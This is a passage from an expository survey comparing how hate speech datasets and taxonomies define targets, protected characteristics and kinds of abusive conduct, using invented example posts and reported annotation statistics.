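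They advise against using "protected group" as the defining feature of hate speech, because readers then need a second definition of which groups are protected, which varies with law and culture. They refer instead to "inherent characteristics that are attributed to that group and shared among its members". This removes the need for a second definition, but "inherent" is also hard to apply, because their optional list of attributes includes social status, which can change within a lifetime. They also state that all hate speech is offensive language, but Cercas Curry and colleagues count some polite or even flattering stereotypes as hate.

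The taxonomy is more convincing as a list of the elements a definition can contain than as a measurement of how definitions differ. Melis and colleagues describe the four foundational elements as present in almost all definitions, but their table marks one of these, the addressed attributes, in only seven of the 20. Some of the marking is also inconsistent. The Dynamic dataset took its definition almost word for word from Warner and Hirschberg, yet the table marks the addressed attributes only in Dynamic's version. It also marks one definition as lacking implicit hate, although that definition covers language that "explicitly or implicitly" threatens or demeans.

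By Melis and colleagues' own count, only three of the 14 elements overlap with the five criteria: the target, the problematic content and the implications. None of the 14 covers who is speaking or whether dominant groups count as targets. The omission of dominant groups matters for Dynamic because Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, gave their annotators a further rule that excludes men, white people and heterosexuals as targets of hate. The borrowed sentence doesn't include this limit, so anyone who compares only the headline definitions will miss it.

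Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, gathered a far larger collection of 493 definitions from more than 100 cultures. It covers five domains:

| Domain | Definitions | Five most common components |
|---|---|---|
| Platform policies | 278 | Disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race |
| Laws | 116 | Race, religion, hate, nationality, ethnicity |
| Wikipedia articles | 49 | Religion, gender, sexual orientation, race, disability |
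| Research papers | 29 | Gender, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity, race |
| Dictionaries | 21 | Attack, gender, sexual orientation, religion, hate |

Korre and colleagues compared the definitions by componential analysis, a method linguists have used since the 1950s to split a word's meaning into features. "Father", for example, has the features parent and male. Software suggested an initial list of components, and three annotators then marked each one as present or absent in each definition and noted any that the list lacked. The components fall into three groups: the target, the intent or purpose, and the act or means.

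Annotators marked a component as present only if the word itself or a derivative appeared in the definition, so "abusive" counted as "abuse" but "hurt" didn't count as "harm". The rule was meant to stop them from grouping synonyms differently. Pairs of annotators still disagreed in some cases (kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.75), mainly because they overlooked components. Korre and colleagues therefore kept every component that any annotator had marked.

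Across the whole collection, the most common components concern the target, especially religion, race, ethnicity and nationality. Age and sex appear less often. The overall ranking needs to be read with care because 56% of the collection is nine technology companies' policies in different translations. If one company adds caste to its policy, caste appears in dozens of entries.

Gender and sexual orientation are both among the top five components of hate speech definitions in research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, but neither is in the top five for laws. A definition taken from the academic literature is therefore likely to cover groups that many hate speech laws leave out.

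### A definition from an American encyclopedia

Researchers often borrow definitions. Korre and colleagues found that 17 of about 30 research papers took theirs from another paper, a law or a platform policy. One of the most popular comes from John Nockleby's entry on hate speech in the *Encyclopedia of the American Constitution* (2000). It covers any communication that disparages a person or group on the basis of a characteristic such as race, colour, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality or religion.

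In 2019 Mulki and colleagues used Nockleby's definition for a dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic, which people speak in Syria, Jordan and Israel, among other places. Korre and colleagues compared the definition with the hate speech laws of those three countries. Nockleby's definition includes gender and sexual orientation as bases for hate speech, but none of the laws mentions either. Israel's law covers persecution, humiliation and displays of hostility, whereas Jordan's and Syria's concern speech that stirs up strife or prejudice between groups.

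Korre and colleagues conclude that borrowing can bring in elements that don't suit the culture. They recommend consulting local legislation or stating that the definition isn't tied to any culture. Documenting the choice is sensible, but the case doesn't show that Mulki and colleagues chose badly. A criminal law defines what the state will punish, and people in the same country may consider many other things hateful. A dataset built strictly on these three laws would have no category for attacks on women or gay people, however common they were.

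Marking components by the words in a definition can also miss a target or include one that the definition mentions only in an exemption. The comparison lists race as the only target in Syrian law, although the article it quotes also prohibits stirring up sectarian strife and conflict between sects. It lists religion among the targets in Israeli law, but the quoted text uses the word "religious" only to exempt quoting scripture and observing rituals.

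Definitions can also change when a new dataset adopts them. Melis and colleagues print several of them side by side. De Gibert and colleagues (2018) kept most of Nockleby's sentence but replaced "a person or a group" with a target group of people, which, read literally, excludes attacks on one person. Founta and colleagues took Davidson's definition, added individuals to the possible targets, and added a list of attributes such as race and disability. Davidson's version would cover an insult to cyclists or accountants as a group, but Founta's probably wouldn't, although its "such as" allows for attributes that aren't listed.

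### Four definitions side by side

The next table compares the hate speech definitions in four English datasets. It follows the comparison by Paschalides and colleagues and adds details from the definitions themselves. "Stance" is the writer's attitude to the hateful content, such as whether the writer endorses it or only reports it. HateXplain's column uses the definition from Davidson and colleagues as a proxy. Wang and colleagues also list HateXplain among the datasets with no reported definition.

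| | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain (proxy) | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against group; not men, white people or heterosexuals | A person or group | A social group or its members | A protected group, or a person attacked for belonging to one |
| Identities | Open list, including ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, immigration status and class | Actual or perceived innate characteristics | Any social group | Fixed list: age, disability, gender identity, marriage, pregnancy, race (including nationality), religion, sex, sexual orientation |
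| Conduct | Derogation, animosity (subtle or implicit abuse), dehumanisation, threats, support for hateful entities | Hostile and malicious language motivated by bias | Expressing hatred, or intending to demean, humiliate or insult | Abuse |
| Stance | Must be intentional; reporting or rejecting hate doesn't count | Silent | Depends on context; everyday in-group use and quoted lyrics are not automatically hate | Counterspeech (text that answers or condemns hate), negated hate and reclaimed slurs don't count |

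To test models question by question, Paschalides and colleagues turned each definition into a rule. For MHS, HateXplain and HateCheck, the rule has two conditions:

hate = covered target AND abusive conduct

For HateCheck, both conditions must concern the same target. "My Muslim neighbours are lovely, but traffic wardens are idiots" mentions a protected group and contains an insult, but the insult is aimed at somebody else. Dynamic's rule is longer:

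hate = intentional AND (support for a hateful entity OR (covered target AND hostile conduct))

Dynamic's "support" branch has no equivalent in the other three definitions. Praising a violent supremacist organisation without mentioning its victims is hate speech under Dynamic's rule. An annotator using the two-condition rule would first have to decide that the praise itself targets a group. Khurana and colleagues' fourth criterion raises the same difficulty because it requires a reference to the people under attack.

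These rules are interpretations, and small changes in wording can matter. The MHS definition requires language that is "hostile and malicious", but Paschalides and colleagues used the paraphrase "hostile or malicious", which is easier to satisfy.

Now take four invented posts:

1. "Men are hopeless with children and always will be."
2. "Martin, you're a selfish fool and the whole club knows it."
3. "Ever since the 'new arrivals' turned up, I count my garden tools every night."
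4. "A man on the bus called my neighbour a [slur]. Nobody should have to put up with that."

The verdicts below are the author's reading of the definitions, not labels from the datasets' annotators. "Silent" means the definition doesn't address that point.

| Post | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain (proxy) | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insult to men | Not hate: men are excluded | Unclear: sex is innate, but the remark may not be malicious. Silent on dominant groups | Hate, if the writer means to demean men. Silent on dominant groups | Hate, if the insult amounts to abuse. Silent on how severe abuse must be |
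| 2. Personal insult | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate |
| 3. Coded remark about immigrants | Hate: animosity covers implied abuse | Unclear: immigration status may not be innate. Silent on implied abuse | Probably hate. Silent on immigration status and implied abuse |
| 4. Condemning a slur | Not hate: the writer rejects it | Probably not hate. Silent on stance | Not hate in context. Silent on condemnation | Not hate: counterspeech |

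The personal insult is easy to classify because it doesn't refer to a group. It would still fall outside all four definitions if Martin were an immigrant, since the writer attacks him for being selfish. In HateXplain's three-label scheme, it would presumably be "offensive".

The fourth post is nearly as easy for a reader who considers the whole message. Two of the definitions have an explicit rule for such posts. One way Vidgen and colleagues had annotators make a hateful example harmless was to quote or comment on the hateful text. The MHS definition has no such rule. Most people would still conclude that the writer isn't hostile to the neighbour's group, but an annotator who focuses on the slur could decide otherwise without violating the definition.

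How to classify the remark about garden tools depends first on what "new arrivals" means. If the phrase refers to a couple who have just moved in next door, the post isn't about immigrants. If it means immigrants, the post implies that they steal, and Dynamic's definition clearly covers it. MHS is harder to apply because nobody is born an immigrant, though an annotator might decide that the writer is really objecting to the newcomers' ethnicity. HateCheck's list includes nationality and national origin but not immigration status, so the definition alone would leave an annotator less certain. Immigrants are evidently meant to qualify, because they are one of the seven groups in the test sentences.

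The definitions disagree most about the insult to men. Dynamic excludes it outright, while HateCheck's definition and the proxy for HateXplain both appear to include it. But men are not among the seven groups HateCheck covers, so a classifier's score on the test doesn't show how the classifier treats insults to them.

If the post said "women" instead of "men", it would count as hate under Dynamic's definition, and the results under the other three definitions would not change. Neither version would count under the definition Khurana and colleagues built from Dutch law, because an insult based on gender is not enough. Dynamic and the Dutch definition therefore both exclude the original post, but for different reasons, and a researcher who compared their labels only on insults to men would miss that they differ on insults to women.

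## The target: individuals, groups and protected characteristics

The four definitions classify "Men are hopeless with children" differently because they differ on who can be a target of hate. Anyone writing a taxonomy has to decide whether an attack must be based on group membership, which characteristics qualify a group as a target, and whether groups that hold power in a society are included.

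### When an attack on one person counts

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful because it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. It also labels "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful, because artists are not a protected group. A separate label records whether a hateful sentence attacks a whole group or an individual, but both count as hateful.

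Trained classifiers often fail to distinguish abuse of an individual from hate aimed at a protected group. HateCheck contains 65 attacks on individuals that have nothing to do with a protected group. Of the two research classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested, one wrongly flagged 72% of these sentences as hateful and the other 45%.

Sometimes a post that attacks one person states that person's connection to a group. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a post demanding that a man be jailed because he is a Muslim and "so he's a terrorist". The same reasoning would apply to every Muslim.

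Slurs are harder to classify, because a slur can demean a group to which the person addressed doesn't belong. Suppose a teenager calls a straight friend a homophobic name for being timid. On a strict reading of HateCheck's definition this isn't hate, because the teenager isn't attacking the friend for being gay. Liartis and colleagues would include it, because the word spreads a stereotype about gay people whoever receives it. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) similarly instructs language models to count a slur as hate whether or not its recipient belongs to the group.

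### Which characteristics are on the list

A list of protected characteristics can be closed or open. Facebook's policy, which *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* reprints, has a closed list of ten, including caste and serious disease. De Gibert and colleagues leave their list open by ending it with "or other characteristic". The definition that ChatGPT generated ends with "any other immutable characteristic", which would probably exclude homelessness.

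The next table shows where some datasets differ. Besides the four English datasets compared earlier, it includes three others:

- ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments by Mollas and colleagues (2022). *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) gives its characteristics as gender, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, religion, national origin and disability.
- AfriHate, a collection of tweets in 15 African languages. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, had annotators choose from ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and "other".
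- Multilingual HateCheck, which extends HateCheck to ten more languages. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual HateCheck*, chose seven groups for each language to suit the local culture.

| Characteristic | Covered by | Not listed separately in |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | Multilingual HateCheck, in Hindi only | HateCheck, ETHOS |
| Class | Dynamic, Liartis and colleagues | HateCheck, ETHOS |
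| Age | HateCheck, MHS | ETHOS, AfriHate |
| Political opinion | AfriHate, Liartis and colleagues | HateCheck, ETHOS |
| Immigration status | Dynamic | HateCheck, ETHOS |
| Gender identity | HateCheck | ETHOS, AfriHate |

A group can be protected even if a dataset's definition doesn't list it. HateCheck classifies immigrants under national origin, and an AfriHate annotator could use "other" for an attack on pensioners. Multilingual HateCheck's Hindi tests include hate against lower-caste people, although its written definition doesn't mention caste.

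A dataset can name a characteristic but have few or no examples that target it. HateCheck's definition includes age, but pensioners are not among its seven test groups, and neither are men. MHS records age as a target, but *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) shows that posts targeting age are much rarer in MHS than posts about race or gender.

Political opinion is perhaps the most contentious characteristic on these lists. People choose their politics and expect others to criticise them, so a taxonomy that protects political groups may treat fierce disagreement as hate. But politics can be hard to separate from characteristics that nearly every list includes, such as ethnicity. One tweet in AfriHate describes Ewe members of the NDC, a Ghanaian party, as animals. Muhammad and colleagues list its target as politics, although the Ewe are an ethnic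 group.

Political targets can also be common. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), religion, ideology and race were the three largest target categories and together made up more than 62% of the hate speech. The ideology category included liberals, Republicans and feminists. Someone using HateCheck's list would have to leave out the attacks on liberals and Republicans, and decide whether an attack on feminists counts as an attack on women.

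Some teams revise their lists of target groups after testing them. In the pilot for *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019), annotators confused race, ethnicity and nationality so often that the researchers merged all three into "origin". The researchers also added socialists as a target group because many annotators had suggested it.

*Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) shows that adding a group to the list of protected groups can change whether a sentence counts as hateful. Its experiment added Trump voters, homeless people and furries (people who identify with human-like animal characters) to HateCheck. HateCheck's sentences come from templates with a gap for the group's name, so the researchers could produce 460 test sentences for each new group, 354 of them hateful. They then added the groups to the written policy that their system consults. A sentence calling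 Trump voters disgusting would be non-hateful under HateCheck's original list but is hateful under the new one.

### Whether dominant groups can be targets

Two definitions can list the same characteristics, such as race and sex, and still protect different people. A symmetrical rule covers every race and sex, so it protects white people and men too. A rule based on vulnerability protects only groups that face discrimination or have less power.

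Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, checked six datasets for their position on this:

| Position on dominant groups | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Included | MHS, HateXplain |
| Excluded | Dynamic, Waseem and Hovy (2016) |
| Not stated | Davidson and colleagues, Founta and colleagues |

Some of these entries are interpretations. The MHS question for annotators refers only to "a person or group". The entry for *HateXplain* (2020) is inferred from its list of targets, which includes both men and women, both Caucasian and African, and both Christian and Jewish. *HateXScore* (2026) interprets platform policies in the same way, and its lists include heterosexual people and Brahmins, who have traditionally ranked highest in the Hindu caste system.

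The main argument for symmetry is equal treatment. A moderator who removes "Women are hopeless drivers" but keeps "Men are hopeless with children" has to explain why only one of two similar insults breaks the rules. A symmetrical rule is also easier to apply, because annotators don't need to know which groups hold power. That varies by place, and an annotator may not know where a post comes from. Christians, for example, are a majority in Italy but a small minority in Pakistan. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of men and white people as the dominant groups to test reflects a Western perspective.

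The argument for a vulnerability rule is that similar words can have very different effects on different groups. An insult to a group that already faces discrimination adds to its disadvantage and may help drive its members out of public discussion. By contrast, few men lose a job or go unheard because of jokes about their parenting. A symmetrical rule could also lead to the removal of complaints about discrimination, such as "White people never believe us about this", if annotators treat any negative generalisation about a race as hate.

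The vulnerability rule is harder to apply to people who belong to several groups. A gay man or a disabled white person can still be a target in Dynamic, so its annotators must work out which part of the person's identity the writer is attacking.

A classifier may not learn the rule a team chooses. Khurana and colleagues added men and white people to HateCheck's templates and tested classifiers trained on each of the six datasets. The classifiers trained on Dynamic followed the exclusion for men but treated insults to white people as hate. In Dynamic's training data, 746 texts containing "white" were hateful and 394 were not. Many of the hateful texts expressed white superiority, so the classifiers probably learned to associate the word with hate even though white people were not the victims.

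The MHS classifiers made the opposite error and failed to recognise hate against men. Only 120 of the 528 training texts that mentioned men had the hate label, and annotators had labelled very similar insults differently. The classifiers also missed much of the hate against other groups, so their failure on men may have little to do with the rule on dominant groups.

### Waseem and Hovy's eleven-point test

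Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, built one of the earliest widely used hate speech datasets around the idea of unequal power. They drew on critical race theory, a body of scholarship about how institutions and everyday practices maintain racial inequality. One source was Peggy McIntosh's list of the privileges that white people enjoy, such as being sure of an audience. Waseem and Hovy reversed some of these privileges to find ways of putting minorities at a disadvantage, and added other criteria from common sense. A tweet meets their test if it does any one of the following:

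1. Uses a sexist or racial slur.
2. Attacks a minority.
3. Tries to silence a minority.
4. Criticises a minority without a well-founded argument.
5. Promotes hate speech or violent crime without directly using it.
6. Criticises a minority with a straw man argument, which misstates the opposing view.
7. Blatantly misrepresents the truth, or uses unfounded claims to distort views of a minority.
8. Supports a problematic hashtag, such as "#BanIslam".
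9. Negatively stereotypes a minority.
10. Defends xenophobia or sexism.
11. Comes from an account with an offensive screen name, is ambiguous at best, and deals with a topic covered by another point.

Six of the eleven points refer to a minority. Women are not a numerical minority, so the word has to mean a group with less power. Some points also require more than reading the tweet. Under the fourth, an annotator has to judge whether criticism of a minority is well founded, and annotators with different politics may disagree.

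Waseem and Hovy collected 136,052 tweets over two months by searching for slurs and for terms that often appeared in hateful tweets. They labelled 16,914 of them as racism, sexism or neither:

| Label | Tweets | Users who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 3,383 | 613 |
| Racism | 1,972 | 9 |
| Neither | 11,559 | 614 |

The nine users sent an average of 219 racist tweets each. A classifier trained on these tweets may therefore learn how these users write, or what they write about, instead of how to recognise racism.

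An outside annotator, a gender studies student, reviewed Waseem and Hovy's labels. Agreement was high (kappa 0.84), but it is easier to agree with existing labels than to match them when labelling from scratch. Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements. One was over a tweet telling Kat, a contestant on the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, that the others had "fought hard too". Waseem and Hovy thought it singled out a woman, while the reviewer thought it was about how hard the contestants had worked. Both could accept that sexist attacks on individuals count and still disagree about whether this tweet was one.

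### What two labels leave out

The racism label covers religion as well as race. The most frequent words in posts with this label include "islam", "muslims" and "jews", so researchers can't use the label to separate racial from religious hatred. To test classifiers trained on this dataset with HateCheck's sentences, Khurana and colleagues had to fit HateCheck's target groups to the dataset's labels. They counted attacks on women and trans people as sexism, and attacks on Black people, Muslims and immigrants as racism. They labelled attacks on gay or disabled people "neither", the label also used for harmless posts.

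The scheme also has no label for a tweet that is both racist and sexist. The three counts add up to the total, so each tweet has one label. An annotator who reads "Muslim women are too stupid to vote" has to choose between racism and sexism, so the label records only part of the attack.

Longer lists have the same problem if annotators can choose only one target. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, the three annotators each chose a different target for 86 hateful tweets. One tweet called Clinton an old socialist millionaire and added a sexist insult. One annotator chose gender and another chose ideology, and the tweet supports both choices. A majority vote would leave the target undecided, although the annotators had probably noticed different parts of the same attack.

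Letting annotators select several targets avoids forcing them to choose one. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* labels each MHS post with every target that at least half of its annotators selected, so a post can have both "gender" and "race". These two labels still don't show whether the writer attacked Black women in particular or insulted women and Black people separately. For this or a similar reason, Vidgen and colleagues gave Dynamic's annotators a few combined identities, such as "Muslim women", along with a list of 29 single identities. Annotators could also name identities that weren't on the list.

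### A taxonomy for one target

Instead of covering more groups, a team can study one in detail. Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, collected Reddit conversations from 34 forums that were misogynistic or discussed related subjects, and from 71 random forums. Six trained annotators read each conversation in order. Two or three of them labelled each entry, and they settled disagreements in meetings with an expert. The taxonomy first separates misogynistic from other content, then divides misogyny into four categories that can overlap:

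| Category | What it covers | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | Claims that women are intellectually, morally, physically or sexually inferior | 285 |
| Pejoratives | Insulting names for women, including coded ones such as "Stacy" | 276 |
| Treatment | Threats, and disrespectful ways of treating women | 103 |
| Gendered personal attacks | Misogynistic abuse of a particular person | 35 |

Guest and colleagues' treatment category covers threats and disrespectful treatment, which includes controlling women, as in "I would never let my girlfriend do that". An annotator using a general definition of hate would probably pass over this sentence, because it contains no slur, insult or threat and mentions only one woman. Other types of disrespectful treatment are manipulating women and describing them as sexual conquests. There were 85 labels for disrespectful treatment and 18 for threats, so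 a scheme that recorded only threats would miss most of the category.

Guest and colleagues label "Girls love your money more than you" as a claim of moral inferiority. A general scheme might label it as a stereotype, but usually wouldn't record the stereotype's content. Claims of moral inferiority made up 148 of the 285 derogation labels, and claims of intellectual inferiority only 32. Researchers can therefore see that these forums more often portrayed women as untrustworthy or promiscuous than as unintelligent.

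The scheme also separates misogynistic abuse from other abuse of women. Annotators found 64 personal attacks on women, half of them misogynistic. They also found two misogynistic attacks on men, which a rule based only on the victim's gender would have missed. But annotators struggled to decide when a personal attack was misogynistic. Before the meetings, kappa for this category was 0.145, compared with 0.559 for pejoratives. The category is small, so its kappa is uncertain, but the gap is consistent with the difficulty Waseem and Hovy had with the tweet to Kat.

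This detail has drawbacks. A racist post with no misogyny is labelled "none of the categories", the same label given to harmless conversation. The finer categories are also too small to train a classifier on. Even when the task was only to decide whether an entry was misogynistic, the classifier with the best F1 found only 52 of 103 misogynistic test entries and wrongly flagged 86 others.

### Targets that researchers define, label and actually collect

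Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, investigated which targets appear across the field. They searched three academic databases for English-language papers published up to March 2022, and narrowed 2,533 results to 341 papers that introduced 492 datasets. They distinguished three kinds of target:

- Conceptualised targets appear in the researchers' definition of hate.
- Operationalised targets are ones that the researchers took practical steps to capture, for instance through search terms or labels.
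- Detected targets appear in the posts themselves, whether or not the researchers planned for them.

The first two were often hard to tell apart in the papers, so Yu and colleagues combined them for the full collection. On this measure, 314 datasets (64%) named at least one target group. Race appeared in 38% of all datasets, gender in 35%, religion in 32%, sexuality in 22% and political affiliation in 19%. Age, class and body image were rare. Race was the most common target in English and German datasets, gender in Spanish and French ones, and religion in Arabic and Turkish ones.

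A closer comparison covered 15 well-known English datasets that were easy to obtain. Only three of the research teams labelled or otherwise captured the same targets they had named in their definition. Seven teams named targets in their definition but never recorded which target each post attacked. Often their annotation instructions mentioned the targets, but annotators only had to answer whether a post was hateful. Two teams captured targets they hadn't originally defined. One of them set out to study hatred of immigrants and added politicians after noticing how many posts discussed them. The remaining three teams neither defined nor captured targets.

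Yu and colleagues then searched the hateful posts for words associated with 11 types of target. In datasets with stated targets, a single type outside those targets accounted for up to 16% of the hateful posts. A classifier trained on such posts may learn the wrong association. For example, if a dataset's hateful posts about women also tend to attack left-wing politics, a classifier trained on it to detect misogyny may flag political opinions.

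The figures for detected targets are rough, partly because a word for a group can appear in a post that attacks somebody else. Yu and colleagues checked 33 posts by hand and found that the word list had identified a correct target in 21. They didn't measure how many targets the list missed. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, it detected almost no targets involving race or religion, although 1,972 tweets were labelled as racism. The list may have missed these targets, or many of the tweets may no longer have been available, since Waseem and Hovy released only tweet identifiers and labels.

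Even so, some of the imbalances are too large to dismiss easily. Davidson's definition covers any social group. Of the tweets that Davidson's annotators labelled as hate, the word list assigned 33% to race, 23% to gender and 23% to sexuality, but only 2% to religion and 1% to age. A classifier trained on these tweets would have few examples of hatred towards Muslims or pensioners to learn from.

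## The conduct: explicit and implicit abuse, kinds of attack, and exceptions

A text's conduct is what it does to its target. "Immigrants can't cook" and "Let's run the immigrants out of town" have the same target, but only the second is a threat. Taxonomies of conduct usually separate kinds of attack, and some also record how openly the writer attacks. They also need exceptions, because people repeat hateful words to condemn them or use slurs among friends.

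### A grid built on two questions

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, argued that researchers on hate speech, cyberbullying and trolling were often working on the same problems in parallel. They thought that two questions accounted for most of the differences between these tasks. One is whether the abuse is directed at a particular person or entity, or generalised to a whole category of people. The other is whether it is explicit, so that the words themselves are plainly capable of abuse, or implicit, so that the reader has to work it out from sarcasm, code or context. Together the questions make a grid, filled here with invented examples:

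| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "You're an idiot, Martin." | "Well done, Martin. Did that take you all week?" |
| Generalised | "Immigrants are idiots." | "Funny how the bikes started vanishing when the new families moved in." |

Cyberbullying belongs in the top row because it has a particular victim, and it can be explicit or implicit. Waseem and colleagues also put trolling in that row, treating it as abuse directed at an online community. Hate speech can fall in any of the four cells, since a writer can attack one person for belonging to a group or attack the whole group.

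Waseem and colleagues expected directed abuse to be easier to annotate, because annotators can identify the victim and ask whether the message attacks that person. They cited 93% agreement in a cyberbullying study and kappas of about 0.60 to 0.80 in work on harassment, offensive language and hate speech. But a percentage and a kappa are not comparable, and annotators can rarely tell from a single message whether bullying is repeated.

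They recommended using expert annotators who know the community to label implicit abuse. Users of some forums, for example, used "skypes" as a code word for Jews, which an outsider would probably read as a reference to video calls.

Different cells also require different features, which are the properties of a text that a classifier uses. To detect directed abuse, a classifier needs to find the target, so usernames, proper names and pronouns help. The vocabulary of generalised abuse varies by target group, so researchers may need separate word lists. Word lists also suit explicit abuse, but they work badly for implicit abuse, where a code word usually also has an innocent meaning. Waseem and colleagues suggested adding information from outside the text, such as the characteristics of the people involved. Classifiers now learn most features without anyone choosing them, so the advice on features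 has dated more than the advice on annotation.

The grid leaves out several distinctions that other taxonomies depend on. It doesn't separate personal insults from hate aimed at one person. Waseem and colleagues' examples of directed, explicit abuse include both a plain insult and a tweet attacking a user with ethnic and homophobic slurs. The grid also doesn't distinguish between kinds of attack, so "Immigrants are idiots" is in the same cell as "Let's run the immigrants out of town". "Martin, you're as useless as every other pensioner" fits both the directed and generalized rows. And because a word is explicit if it has the potential to be abusive, a reclaimed slur counts as explicit before anyone has decided whether it is abuse.

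### Labelling explicitness

In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (2020), Caselli, Basile and colleagues twice applied the distinction between explicit and implicit abuse to the tweets from the SemEval 2019 competition on offensive language, using different rules each time.

Under the first rule, an offensive tweet was explicit if it contained a profanity or slur, and implicit otherwise. Of the 4,400 offensive training tweets, 2,901 (66%) were explicit. One of them was a compliment that called a woman "hot af", where "af" stands for a phrase containing a swear word.

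For the second round, Caselli and colleagues defined abusive language as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend other people over their qualities, opinions or actions. Swearing at nobody in particular no longer counted. Explicit abuse now had to be visible in the text, but it didn't require profanity. A command such as "Go to hell!" or a noun such as "sociopath" could be enough. Implicit abuse had to be inferred, for example from irony or a rhetorical question. Of the same 4,400 tweets, 46% were explicitly abusive, 16.5% implicitly abusive and 37.5% not abusive.

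The last group is a mixture. It includes harmless tweets, but also tweets that nobody could interpret without seeing the conversation.

Three of the researchers tested the guidelines by each labelling the same 100 tweets. All three agreed on 63 of them, with a kappa of 0.61. They then discussed their disagreements and labelled the tweets again. Kappa rose to 0.86, partly because they had already talked about the same tweets. They had trouble with mild words such as "weirdo", with irony, and with separating implicit abuse from a negative opinion. For example, one tweet said that gun control should consist of keeping firearms from thieves and children. One annotator read it as implicit abuse, while the other two saw only sarcasm about a policy.

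A classifier trained on these labels found about half of the explicit abuse in the test set but only about 10% of the implicit abuse (roughly 7 of 72 tweets). It had few implicit examples to learn from, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from implicitness itself. On HatEval, a dataset about hatred of women and immigrants, a classifier trained on labels that follow the new definition reached a macro-F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.53 for one trained on the original offensive labels for the same tweets.

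### Five types of hate in Dynamic

The Dynamic dataset categorizes hate by what the text does. Vidgen and colleagues built it in four rounds of about 10,000 texts each. They began with a classifier trained on 11 earlier datasets and asked trained annotators to write texts that it would misclassify. After each round, they trained a new classifier on data that included these texts, and the annotators tried to fool it.

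In the first round the annotators used their own ideas. In the second they had a list of known weaknesses to exploit, such as misspellings, rhetorical questions and hateful remarks phrased with words like "love". In the last two rounds they adapted material from real hateful websites, and in the fourth each annotator concentrated on one target group. From the second round on, half of the texts were edits that reversed another text's label, for instance by replacing "black people" with "the local council". The dataset has 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful.

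The annotators didn't record the type of hate in the first round, so the table covers the 15,065 hateful texts from the other three rounds. The examples are invented. The last column shows how often texts written to fool the classifier did so.

| Type | Definition | Example | Share | Fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation | Openly attacks, demonises, demeans or insults a group | "Immigrants are idiots." | 66% | 28% |
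| Animosity | Abuses a group in an implicit or subtle way | "I count my garden tools now the 'new arrivals' are here." | 23% | 46% |
| Dehumanisation | Treats people as less than human | "Immigrants are leeches." | 6% | 25% |
| Threatening language | Intends, supports or encourages harm to a group | "Let's run the immigrants out of town." | 4% | 18% |
| Support for hateful entities | Glorifies or justifies hateful acts, organisations or people | "The men who smashed the mosque's windows are heroes." | 1% | 55% |

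The classifiers performed worst on animosity and support for hateful entities. Supportive texts may not mention the victims, so identifying them as hateful requires knowing what the praised person or organisation did. The result for support is less certain, however, because the dataset has only 207 texts of this type.

The shares reflect what the annotators chose to write, and they look very different in a dataset of real conversations. In *Introducing CAD* (the Contextual Abuse Dataset), Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) labelled Reddit discussions using nearly the same five types. Of the labels for abuse of an identity group, 58% were animosity and 38% derogation. Threats, dehumanisation and glorification together made up only 4%, compared with about 11% in Dynamic. CAD isn't a random sample of Reddit either, since the researchers picked forums where they expected abuse. Still, a classifier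 trained mainly on open insults would have been trained on few examples of animosity, the most common kind of identity-group abuse in those forums.

Dynamic's five types also combine two distinctions. Derogation and animosity differ in how openly the writer attacks, while threats and dehumanisation are kinds of attack. "It would be a shame if something happened to that hostel" is an implicit threat. Each text in Dynamic has only one type, so the label can record that this one is a threat or that it is implicit, but not both.

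Agreement between annotators fell as animosity became more common. Animosity rose from 15% of the hateful texts in the second round to 24% in the third and 29% in the fourth. Over the same rounds, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 and then 0.52. The annotators also started to imitate real hateful content in the third round, so animosity may not be the only cause.

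### Six classes of implicit hate

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) divided implicit hate into six classes. They wanted examples from people who express hate in coded language, so they collected 4.7 million tweets that prominent American hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017. They kept tweets containing words typical of each group's ideology, then removed those that contained swear words or slurs from a list and those that a classifier flagged as offensive.

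Three paid online workers labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. At least two agreed on 95% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 46%. The majority label was explicit hate for 933 tweets, implicit hate for 4,909 and not hate for 13,291.

The workers couldn't apply the six finer classes reliably, with agreement below 30% in trials, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants. They reached a kappa of 0.61 on one batch of 150 tweets and 0.55 on another. The assistants also rejected about 15% of the supposedly implicit tweets as not hateful, which left 4,153.

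Three of the classes were small, so the team used a classifier to find likely examples among unlabelled tweets and added posts from two older datasets. The assistants labelled these as well, bringing the total to 6,346. The table gives each class's share before and after this step, and the share of test examples that the best classifier mistook for non-hate.

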